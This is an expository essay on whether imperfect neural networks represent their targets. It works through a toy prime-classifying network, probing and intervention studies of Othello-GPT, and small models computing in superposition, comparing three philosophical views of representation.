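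Although the Picbreeder skull is not perfectly symmetric, Kumar and colleagues say that its network represents the symmetry, because the network uses mostly the same information to draw both sides. A defender of M\* can agree, since an exact model of this network would include a symmetric pattern as an intermediate step, plus something that disturbs it. By the same reasoning, a network that checked every relevant divisor and then misclassified 49 at the last step would represent the steps of a primality test. So an imperfect output does not show that a network represents only a heuristic, and a defender of the view has to examine the network's internal computation.

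Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations, and they only hypothesize that large language models have them. As evidence, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they say it could have learned either one general procedure for adding things up or separate procedures that cover more cases.

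### Whether anything still counts as an error

If M\* includes every departure from M, the network can never misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we can sometimes prioritize a less accurate model. Many theories hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent. On those theories, a defender who insists on an exact fit must conclude that the network represents nothing, not even the heuristic.

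A more moderate version of the view avoids this. Suppose the neuron for 3 fails to respond to 87, which is 3 times 29, so the network accepts it. The rule that exactly fits the network's answers is now "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, or equal to 87". A moderate defender keeps the original rule and says the neuron misrepresented 87 as not divisible by 3. Accepting 87 is then an error, but accepting 49 is not, because 49 satisfies the rule that explains the network's other answers.

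This is a sensible position, but it gives up the argument from exact fit. The moderate defender prefers a simple rule with one exception to a more complicated rule with none, and Geiger and colleagues gave that same preference as a reason for choosing M.

Another objection is that the view implies that people lack most of the concepts we think they have. Many adults would accept 91 (7 × 13) as prime after checking that it is odd, does not end in 5 and is not a multiple of 3. If they represent only the properties this check tests for, they are not thinking about primes. People also recognise illnesses and forged banknotes by signs that sometimes mislead them, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the concepts of illness and forgery.

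Defenders can reply that people have more than the quick check. An adult who called 91 prime will withdraw the answer on learning that it is 7 times 13, and can probably say what a prime is. These are the abilities that Boge associates with concepts, and the prime network has neither. Someone who knew only the quick check, and saw no reason to reconsider when shown the factors of 91, might lack the concept. Boge similarly suggests that plants may have proxies instead of concepts.

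The reply lets people keep their concepts, but it also means that tracking alone does not determine content. The adult's quick check accepts the same numbers as the network's output neuron. If the adult is wrong about 91 and the network is not, the difference must come from what else the adult knows and can do. Showing that a language model uses a heuristic for some problem therefore does not show that it lacks the concept. If the model first accepts 91 as prime but rejects it after working out the factors, it has more in common with the adult than with the prime network.

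## The view that representation is a matter of degree and purpose

On a third view, whether a system represents primes has no single yes-or-no answer, because the question doesn't specify how close a match it requires or what the answer is for. For example, the adult and the prime network both accept 91 as prime, but the adult would later withdraw the answer. That difference matters to a teacher, but not to someone who only wants a quick list of likely primes.

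### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that even they could agree on one concept of representation. They sort the existing concepts into three levels:

1. Representation as information: a state represents whatever it carries information about.
2. Representation as usable information: the information must matter for some goal and have a format that a later process could read.
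3. Representation as information actually used: the state must affect what the system does.

They do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. The prime network gets a different answer at each one.

At the level of information, the network represents primality, because its three inner neurons reduce the uncertainty about whether a number is prime. But the input digits identify the number and so remove that uncertainty entirely, which means that at this level they represent primality better than anything inside the network does. No network could improve on them, because processing cannot add information about the input.

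This level also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, but their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Similarly, a network that labeled every prime "not prime" and every other number "prime" would carry complete information about primality. If a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, a researcher at this level can say only that it represents "a face or an outlet".

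At the level of usable information, researchers have to choose a task and a kind of readout, which makes misrepresentation possible. If the task is to recognise other people, the brain area misrepresents the outlet as a face. For the prime network, suppose the task is to label primes using a linear probe on the three inner neurons. For numbers up to 100, the probe does much better than always answering "not prime", so the neurons represent primality fairly well. For numbers up to 10,000, only 46% of those that activate none of the three neurons are prime. A probe trained for accuracy could do no better than always answering "not prime", so by this measure the neurons do not represent primality at all over that range.

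At the level of actual use, information counts as represented only if it affects what the system does. Suppose the network had a fourth inner neuron that detected multiples of 7 but had no connection to the output. A probe on all four neurons could correctly reject 49, 77 and 91, but the network would still accept them. The fourth neuron would represent divisibility by 7 at the level of usable information, but not at the level of actual use. The neurons for 2, 3 and 5 pass this stricter test.

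Even evidence of how something is used may not determine what it represents. Baker and colleagues note that biologists know which part of a frog's brain triggers its strike at prey but still dispute what that part represents. The prime network's output neuron raises the same problem. It is the last step in the network, so its only users are outside, and content can shift with the user. An infant's distress, for example, may represent discomfort to the infant but a need for help to its parents. Similarly, the output neuron's activity means "prime" to someone compiling a list of primes but "not ruled out yet" to a program that will run a slower test afterwards.

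Distinguishing the levels settles some disagreements. A researcher who finds primality with a probe and another who finds that the network uses only three divisors can both be right, because they mean different things by "represents". But people who agree that a network represents only what it uses can still disagree about whether the output neuron represents "prime" or "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5".

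### What the claim has to explain

Geiger and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how researchers map an algorithm onto a network. They cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on the mapping's complexity, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit in the network. Saying that a network implements a particular algorithm is therefore informative only if something restricts the mapping. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction depends on the explanation's purpose.

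On this view, any mapping that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is enough to explain one fixed set of answers from one network at one time. But if the aim is to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs or after more training, the mapping has to work for those cases too. Huang and colleagues found that knowing the relevant internal variables helped to predict how models would perform on variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might have to do the same with Turkish lira.

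This concern with prediction also explains why they say that a child who can compare faces but not arrows represents sameness at best "within some limited domain". This weaker claim is reasonable because the limit reflects something about the child. The prime network makes no errors from 6 to 48, but arithmetic sets that range, not the network. Saying that the network "represents primes up to 48" therefore describes where the heuristic happens to work, not how the network represents numbers.

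### Networks as idealised models

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* compares networks with scientific models, which can match their subjects in more or less detail. In a fine-grained model, most parts stand for something. For example, each term in a linear formula that predicts people's weight from their height and age describes the contribution of one factor. Most parts of a highly idealised model don't stand for anything in the subject. Lattice gas automata, which simulate fluids on a flat grid, can reproduce the large-scale flow of a real fluid even though the grid doesn't correspond to anything in the fluid.

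The paper places trained networks at the idealised end. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, so each network as a whole represents its subject, but there is no good general reason to think that its neurons or layers represent particular aspects of it. The paper argues that the layers may only be transforming numbers, although people often say that each layer builds more abstract concepts from those in the layer before. A photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard, even if it preserves much of the information about the trees. The paper also argues that individual neurons are unlikely to have meanings of their own if every neuron contributes to representing everything and a small change in training can alter what each one contributes.

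On this account, the prime network represents primes as a rough model would, by ignoring every divisor above 5. *It's not a game* (2019) defends simple models in science on the grounds that they trade precision for generality, and that a model can distort its subject without misrepresenting it if people interpret it appropriately. For example, the prime heuristic wrongly includes 49 if we read it as a list of primes, but it is true without exception if we take it to mean only that it accepts every prime above 5.

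This is probably the most natural way to give an imperfect network partial credit. The claim about parts is less convincing. The 2023 paper says only that evidence for meaningful parts was lacking, and researchers have since found such parts, including the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified in language models. Meaningful parts can also exist when many neurons share the work. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs are alike. Researchers could not match the steps of the task to groups of neurons, but after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activations, they could match the steps to directions that span many neurons.

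Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a different objection to the comparison. Scientists who use a simplified model know what its parts stand for, and they learn about the subject by reasoning about those parts. Users of a standard network just read off its output, so if it classifies 49 as prime, they conclude that 49 is prime. Kieval argues that if this is enough for representation, the concept of representation risks becoming trivial. He proposes building knowledge of the subject into the network's architecture, which gives its designers some reason to expect its internal states to track patterns that generalise.

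That reason can be weak. Designers could reserve one neuron for each prime divisor up to 31 and let training set the weights. But if the training examples stopped at 100, the neurons for 11 and above would have nothing useful to learn, because every composite number up to 100 has a prime factor of 7 or less.

### Degrees need a scale

Some evidence suggests that networks can differ in how close they come to computing a concept in general. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares networks that learn to judge whether two things are the same. In "rich" training, the weights of the inner neurons change substantially to suit the task, while in "lazy" training they stay close to their random starting values. Networks with richer training tended to need fewer examples and were less sensitive to irrelevant details. In one task with images made of two patches,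 some of their neurons had opposite weights for the two patches, which in effect subtracts one patch from the other. Identical patches cancel out, whatever they show, so activity in such a neuron is evidence that the patches differ.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and used interventions to find out how far the addition had progressed at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers, hypotheses such as "this layer contains the sum of the first two numbers" correctly predicted the effects of some interventions but not others.

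They concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, and replaced a single hypothesis that had seemed to hold to some degree with a combination of more definite hypotheses, each covering some of the inputs. The more inputs a combination covered, the less accurately it predicted the effects of interventions.

The choice of scale can change which of two networks counts as closer to the target. For example, one network might follow the patched rule, with four divisors and five stored answers, while the compressed network runs eleven divisor tests on six neurons. Interference might make the compressed network misclassify 4% of numbers, spread evenly over the range.

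| Scale | Patched rule | Compressed network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 1 to 100 | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy from 1 to 1,000 | 93.7% | 96% |
| Number of the eleven divisor tests it runs | 4 | 11 |
| Whether switching one test on or off leaves the others unchanged | Yes | Not always |

The patched rule is better for labelling small numbers, and the compressed network is better for larger ones. A researcher intervening on the tests for 2, 3, 5 and 7 would get cleaner results from the patched rule, but one looking for a test for 11 would find it only in the compressed network. There is no neutral way to combine these scales, so "represents primes to a greater degree" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to combine them.

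Agreement between models is a poor substitute for such a scale. Huh and colleagues found that models agree more about which inputs are similar as they grow, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that this agreement does not determine what the models represent. Two copies of the prime heuristic would agree on every number, but both would wrongly classify 49 as prime. Gröger and colleagues also found that much of the agreement between models disappeared after they corrected for accidental correlations.

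### Whether purpose makes the claim empty

On this view, the purpose determines only what to check, and the network's behavior determines the result, so people can't make the claim true just by choosing a convenient purpose. If the purpose is to screen candidates before a slower test, the claim implies that the network will never reject a prime above 5, and it never does. If the purpose is to find very large primes for encryption, the claim implies that most of the numbers the network accepts will be prime. The claim fails for this purpose because about 1 in 230 numbers with about 100 digits is prime, while the heuristic accepts 8 in every 30, so fewer than 2% of the numbers it accepts would be prime.

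Strict standards for claims about representation are compatible with the view that representation depends on purpose. Landau and Keren want stricter standards, but they also question whether it is coherent to assess what a state represents independently of any specific task.

However, the word "represents" can give us a checkable prediction and still not be useful. If we say that the network represents primes for the purpose of labelling the numbers from 1 to 100, we can predict nothing beyond what we already know from its 93% accuracy. The word is useful when it helps us predict the effects of interventions or the network's answers to new inputs. For those purposes, this view agrees with the heuristic view about the prime network, because we can predict from its three divisors that it will accept 119 and 121.

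Supporters of all three views can agree on how the prime network works, but they disagree about which facts determine what it represents.

| | It represents its target imperfectly | It represents only the heuristic | It depends on degree and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the output neuron represent? | "Prime" | "Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" | Either, depending on the task and the user |
| Is accepting 49 a mistake? | Yes | No | Yes for labelling primes, no for screening candidates |
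| Does the way of computing matter? | Less than the function that training or design gave the neuron | Yes, it determines the content | Yes for predicting new answers, less for using answers already checked |
| Does partial computation count? | Yes, as an imperfect version of the whole | Only towards representing the steps the network carries out | Yes, on a stated scale |
| Do errors that follow a heuristic count against the target? | Not if further correction would tend to remove them | Yes, if the heuristic explains the network's answers better | Yes, if the purpose is to predict errors |
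| Does failure on new inputs count against the target? | Not by itself, since people also misapply concepts they have | Yes, if the heuristic predicts the failures | It limits the domain in which the claim holds |

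## Whether many local rules can represent an Othello board

The three views disagree about whether the way a network computes something affects what it represents. The prime network is a poor test of this, because its rule is crude and its answers are often wrong. A better test is a network whose internal state is nearly always right, even though many small, fallible rules seem to produce it. The best-studied example is a network trained on the board game Othello.

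In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns which disc.

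### A network that sees only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. An arbitrary symbol represented each of the 60 playable squares. The network received no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are adjacent.

One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%.

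### Finding the board

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover.

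To test whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed its activations until the probe indicated that one disc had switched colour. They then let the network finish its prediction and checked whether its top predicted moves were legal on the edited board. Measured against that board, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain if the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

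Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work after all if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
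| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe can add evidence about ownership and whose turn it is, but it can't combine them in this way. The network doesn't need colours, since the same rules apply to both players.

The linear probes also made interventions simpler. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's internal board and left only 0.10 errors per position.

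However, the board does not explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

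### The rules behind the board

A person would keep track of the board by updating it after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for a whole game. Each update depends on the one before, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the model would need as many layers as there are moves.

Whether a square is occupied is easy to compute without such updates. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so the network only has to check whether that move has occurred. After the first layer's attention step, which copies information between moves, a probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

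Ownership is harder. A team that reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 proposed that the network works it out with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One of the project's case studies, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traced a rule for the squares directly below A4:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

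The squares become "yours" because the player who played A4 is the opponent of whoever moves next. The rule depends on one neuron in the second layer. A neuron in the first layer signals that A4 has been played, and another blocks the rule if B4 is still empty.

The rule is only a heuristic, because playing A4 may capture discs along a row or diagonal without capturing any in the column. The neuron was active in 44 of the 50 games examined and correctly inactive in the other six, where B4 or C4 was empty. In seven of the 44, at least one of the two squares should have been "mine", but later layers had always corrected the mistake by the fifth layer. In the one position studied in detail, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of a shift towards marking C4 as "yours", so other rules must have contributed most of it.

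The 2024 team also studied how the network uses the board to find legal moves. For example, F2 is legal if it is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine". A blog post, *othello gpt 1* (2025), describes a neuron that responds to exactly this pattern. An 8-by-8 board has 1,036 such patterns. The team used an F1 score to measure how well single neurons detect them. The score is 1 if a neuron is active whenever one of its patterns is present and never otherwise. 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns.

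Switching off such a neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. The effect is specific but small, which suggests that several parts of the network support the same move. In the last layer, switching these neurons off raised the probability by an average of 15%, so they seem to suppress moves there.

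The team concluded that Othello-GPT probably runs a bag of independent heuristics, but could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside them. Finding hundreds of local rules does not show that the model uses nothing else, especially since simple rules are easier to recognise.

### How much the rules explain

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

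Singh and colleagues also tested how local the rules are. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons for the first. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points when the first pattern made it legal and by 3.1 points when the second did. If the model used a single rule for trapping discs in any direction, the two drops should be similar, so the difference supports local rules. But the second drop is too large for the rules to be fully independent, and the researchers think they are missing other mechanisms.

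More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer did not fit a short rule. Some may follow rules too long for the trees to capture, and others may work only in groups. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Jim Maar, 2025) identified "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to another across the board. Singh and colleagues, who cite the paper, describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. If Maar is right, a bag of local rules is at best an incomplete account of how the network tracks ownership.

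None of this counts against the board itself. In another test, Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their linear probes used and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. So although many parts of the network contribute to the board, they seem to write their results in one shared place. (A non-linear copy could have survived the test.)

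### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, each model had an error rate below 0.1% when predicting one move. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. A program that updated the board after its own first move would be as accurate on the second move as on the first.

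Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether the models had similar internal representations by finding a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. For the random games, similarity after mapping ranged from about 73% to 97% when they gave the method no matched examples. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but they compared the models only with each other, not with the true board. These models had seen just 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27–38% of the time. The models' agreement could reflect shared shortcuts. The low error rates with full training data do show that Othello-GPT's success was not limited to one model design.

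### The board and the rules of the game

A network could represent the current board without representing the rules that produced it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) separates these questions by treating Othello's dynamics as the thing to understand and then asking whether a system also represents the board at a given time. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game by three things:

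1. a starting board;
2. a validation rule, which gives the legal moves for any board;
3. an update rule, which gives the new board after any move.

The board changes with every move, while the two rules stay the same throughout the game.

Chawla and colleagues then trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move only needs to be next to one of the player's own discs. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the second game almost as well as probes trained on the second game, so the networks used much the same internal board for both.

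Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For these sequences, a mechanism in the middle layers determined which game's rules the network applied, and changing its activity could switch the network to the other rules. So the network has a vehicle for which game is in progress as well as one for the board. Neither shows that the network represents the content of the rules, since the mechanism might only switch between two sets of local rules.

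Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules more directly in *From States to Dynamics*. Linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The first result is expected because the network's task is to predict legal moves. The second goes further because the output doesn't have to show why a move is illegal, but a network could compute the reason from the board with local rules. They leave open whether the directions the probes found affect the network's predictions.

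A network that relies on the board should also make the same predictions for the same board, regardless of how the game got there. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues found the championship version sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not do this. The championship version also produced mostly invalid games after Vafa and colleagues replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Even non-linear probes misread at least 9.4% of squares in the championship version, which also suggests that it does not rely on an accurate representation of the board.

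Vafa and colleagues also found problems with different boards that allow the same next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces models' tendency to group such boards together to the training task, which directly rewards only features that help predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, even if they will allow different moves later. This is another reason not to infer a complete internal board from correct predictions alone.

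### What the views make of the evidence

For those who think an imperfect network can represent its target, Othello-GPT is a much better example than the prime network. It satisfies all three of Harding's criteria. Probes find information about the board, interventions show that the network uses it, and the games in which the rule for A4 went wrong show that the network can misrepresent the board. In five of those seven games, the network changed a square from "yours" to "mine". Geiger and colleagues said that a model with errors may still be the better description if the larger system tends to correct them. Othello-GPT makes its corrections before it makes a prediction, while the prime network never corrects its error on 49.

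Defenders of the heuristic view have a good case about individual neurons. The neuron for A4 followed its rule in all 50 games, so it plausibly represents "A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied". If so, it was right even in the seven games where B4 or C4 was "mine".

The argument from exact fit is harder to extend to the whole board, because it needs a rival description that matches the network's internal board better than the real board does. For the prime network, "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" was such a description. Nobody has offered one for Othello-GPT, and the real board already fits about 99.6% of squares at the best layer. The 2024 team suggested studying the remaining illegal predictions, which might come from rare positions that the rules handle badly. But a rule that explained these positions would also have to fit all the others.

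So a collection of local rules can produce a representation of the board. It doesn't matter much that each rule is unreliable if the combined result is accurate and the network uses it. The same evidence gives much less support to the claim that Othello-GPT represents the general rules of Othello, because the parts of the network that researchers understand deal with particular squares and lines.

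On the view that representation depends on degree and purpose, whether the network represents the board depends on which version is studied and what question is asked. The internal board is a good guide to the predictions of the version trained on random games, though a less complete one late in the game. In the championship version, the order of the moves can change the prediction, which someone relying on the board alone would miss.

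### If heuristics are all there is

The online essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* proposes that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything neural networks compute. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a logical operation, a sum or a lookup. According to the essay, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Even planning and internal models of the world would consist of heuristics.

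A heuristic can be reliable under this definition. Testing a number for divisibility by 3 would count, and so would combining eleven such tests. A perfect primality test for numbers up to 1,000 would therefore be a bag of heuristics. A network could consist of heuristics in this sense and still compute its target, so we would have to check whether the combination gives the right answers.

The essay says that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour. It says the claim that people can understand the individual heuristics is easier to test. Evidence for this claim from the sixth layer of Othello-GPT is mixed, since short rules fit 913 neurons well but not the other 1,135. The essay also suggests that we might simply say Othello-GPT has learned a world model and ignore the underlying heuristics, but that we would need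 to examine them in more advanced models because those models' world models are likely to be imperfect.

If the hypothesis is right, the useful contrast is between separate rules for separate cases and one rule for all of them. This difference may have little effect on accuracy. In Othello, a list of all 1,036 patterns and the general rule about trapping discs both identify every legal move without error, given the correct board. But the general rule would also work unchanged on a 10-by-10 board, where the list would need another 1,220 patterns.

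## What networks compute when they have too few neurons

The three views also differ on whether a partial computation counts as representing its target. Othello-GPT is too large to settle this question, because researchers understand only some of its neurons. Some researchers have therefore built much smaller networks that compute a known list of functions with fewer neurons than functions. In these networks, they can check each function separately and trace most of the mechanism.

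### Storing features and computing with them

A feature is a property of the input that a network might track, such as whether a text is in French. In a common simplified picture, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A layer with 50 neurons can have at most 50 directions at right angles to each other. With 100 features, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

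In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single readout can still recover each of them to within a chosen tolerance. A neuron that responds to several features is not enough to show superposition, because features whose directions are at right angles can also share neurons.

How much a layer can store depends on the readout. For example, a single number h can store two nonnegative features as the first minus the second. If both features are rare, they are seldom active together, so h nearly always equals the first feature when it is positive and minus the second when it is negative. A ReLU readout can therefore recover both features almost perfectly, while a linear readout recovers only half of the variance of each.

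Storing features is easier than computing them. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, provided only a few inputs are active at once. Linear functions don't count because a network can compute them without ReLUs.

The blog post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a small network that takes a first name and a last name and outputs whether they belong to the same famous athlete. There are eight athletes, so the obvious solution uses eight neurons, but the hand-built network uses only six. Each neuron covers four athletes and becomes active when the first name and the last name both come from its four. A real name such as "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, but "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that cover both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, so a threshold of 2.5 separates real names from false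 ones. Twelve neurons would be enough for 64 athletes.

In a six-neuron network trained on the same task, only some neurons worked this way. Others worked in pairs that give each first name a number, such as +2 for Peyton, and the matching last name its negative. The two numbers add up to zero only for real names. One neuron detects positive sums and the other negative sums. Two such neurons could handle any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name.

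Both networks give the right answer every time, but they compute different things. In the hand-built network, the set of active neurons shows which athlete the names belong to. In the two-neuron network, every real name produces zero, so the network computes whether the names match but not which athlete they belong to. It has replaced the eight recognisers with one simpler function rather than compressing them into two neurons.

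### The network that seemed to compute 100 functions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Braun and colleagues, describes a network with 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x straight to the output, so the network's 50 neurons have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

If the network computed 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and output zero for the rest, its average squared error would be 0.0833 per function, counting only cases where that function's input is active. Each ignored function would have an average squared error of 1/6, because zero is correct for the negative half of its inputs and x² averages 1/3 over the positive half. The other 50 functions would have no error. Bhagat and colleagues report that the trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and responded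 to all 100 inputs in much the same way.

The mixing that accounts for this apparent success came from the bypass. A fixed random matrix first turned the 100 inputs into 1,000 numbers, and its transpose turned them back at the end. The matrix gave each input a random direction, and these directions were only approximately at right angles, so the bypass returned each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons had to correct for this as well as compute the ReLUs. Their task was equivalent to producing

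yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the mixing matrix, M, specifies how much of each input xⱼ goes into label i.

Surprisingly, the extra term makes the task easier. Without mixing, all combinations of the inputs matter equally for the labels. Mixing likely helps by making some combinations matter more than others, so that fifty neurons can cover the most important ones and leave out the rest. This fits the finding that the neurons' weights lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the largest eigenvalues of M.

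Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of mixing. As the amount increased from zero, the error at first fell almost in a straight line. Braun and colleagues had suggested that the bypass helped only by making training easier. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The error immediately rose to 0.0833 or above, so they concluded that the model is not a suitable example of computation in superposition.

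The paper does not fully explain what the network computes. The network responds to all 100 inputs, so it does not simply represent 50 of the functions and ignore the other 50. But its low error is not evidence that it represents 100 ReLUs, because the advantage came from an unintended linear term.

Networks trained with many inputs active at once showed another misleading improvement. They computed about half of the functions properly, and for the rest they used the activity of the other inputs to produce a rough average value. This lowers the average error, but the output for a function in the second group stays about the same whether its own input is 0.9 or −0.9. The network doesn't represent that function, even though it does better on it than if it always output zero.

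### Why the loss matters

Suppose one network makes an error of size e on half of its functions and no error on the rest, while another makes an error of size 0.8e on every function.

| | Error e on half, none on the rest | Error 0.8e on all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, in units of e² | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mean fourth power of the error, in units of e⁴ | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Training on squared error would favour the first network, and training on the fourth power of the error would favour the second. More generally, spreading the error evenly gives a lower squared loss only if each error is below 0.71e, but it gives a lower fourth-power loss if each error is below 0.84e.

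In a 2026 blog post, Linda and Phil examine why squared error so often fails to produce superposition. In their smallest example, a network has two neurons to store three features, exactly one of which is active at a time with a value of 1. A linear readout estimates all three values. The network could give two features a neuron each and drop the third. It could give one feature its own neuron and let the other two share, so the readout estimates both at 1/2 whenever either is active. Or it could represent the three features as directions 120 degrees apart, so the readout gives 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two.

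The table gives the total loss over the three outputs, averaged over the possible active features. Linda and Phil worked out that the squared losses are equal, and the fourth-power losses follow from the same errors.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two features share a neuron | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions at 120 degrees | 1/3 | 1/27 |

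So squared error doesn't favor any of the arrangements, while the fourth power is nine times lower for the third arrangement than for the first. In their experiments with one active feature, squared error produced a different arrangement in almost every run, and the fourth power produced a regular pattern. They expect the arrangements to have equal squared error in larger networks too, but have not proved it. When several features are active at once, they think arrangements without superposition may even have a slightly lower squared error.

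Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that the choice of loss had a large effect in a separate set of 400 small networks. They calculated the interference remaining under the best linear readout as a multiple of the lowest average possible for that number of features and neurons. Interference was 1.0002 times this minimum after training on the fourth power of the error, but between 19 and 32 times the minimum after training on squared error. Every network trained on squared error also had at least one feature that no linear rule could be guaranteed to detect, even with one feature active at a time.

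A score near the minimum, such as 1.0002, shows that the features share the available space evenly. It does not show that the network has learned anything about them, because random directions with no training score between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

### What the fourth-power network does

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the bypass, so the labels contained only the 100 ReLUs. Each input was active 2% of the time, so two were active on average. The network learned all the functions about equally well when the loss used an exponent of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, and ignored half of them only when it used squared error.

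The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and one near −0.02. Each input has large weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so one active neuron is not enough to identify the active input, but the combination of active neurons usually is.

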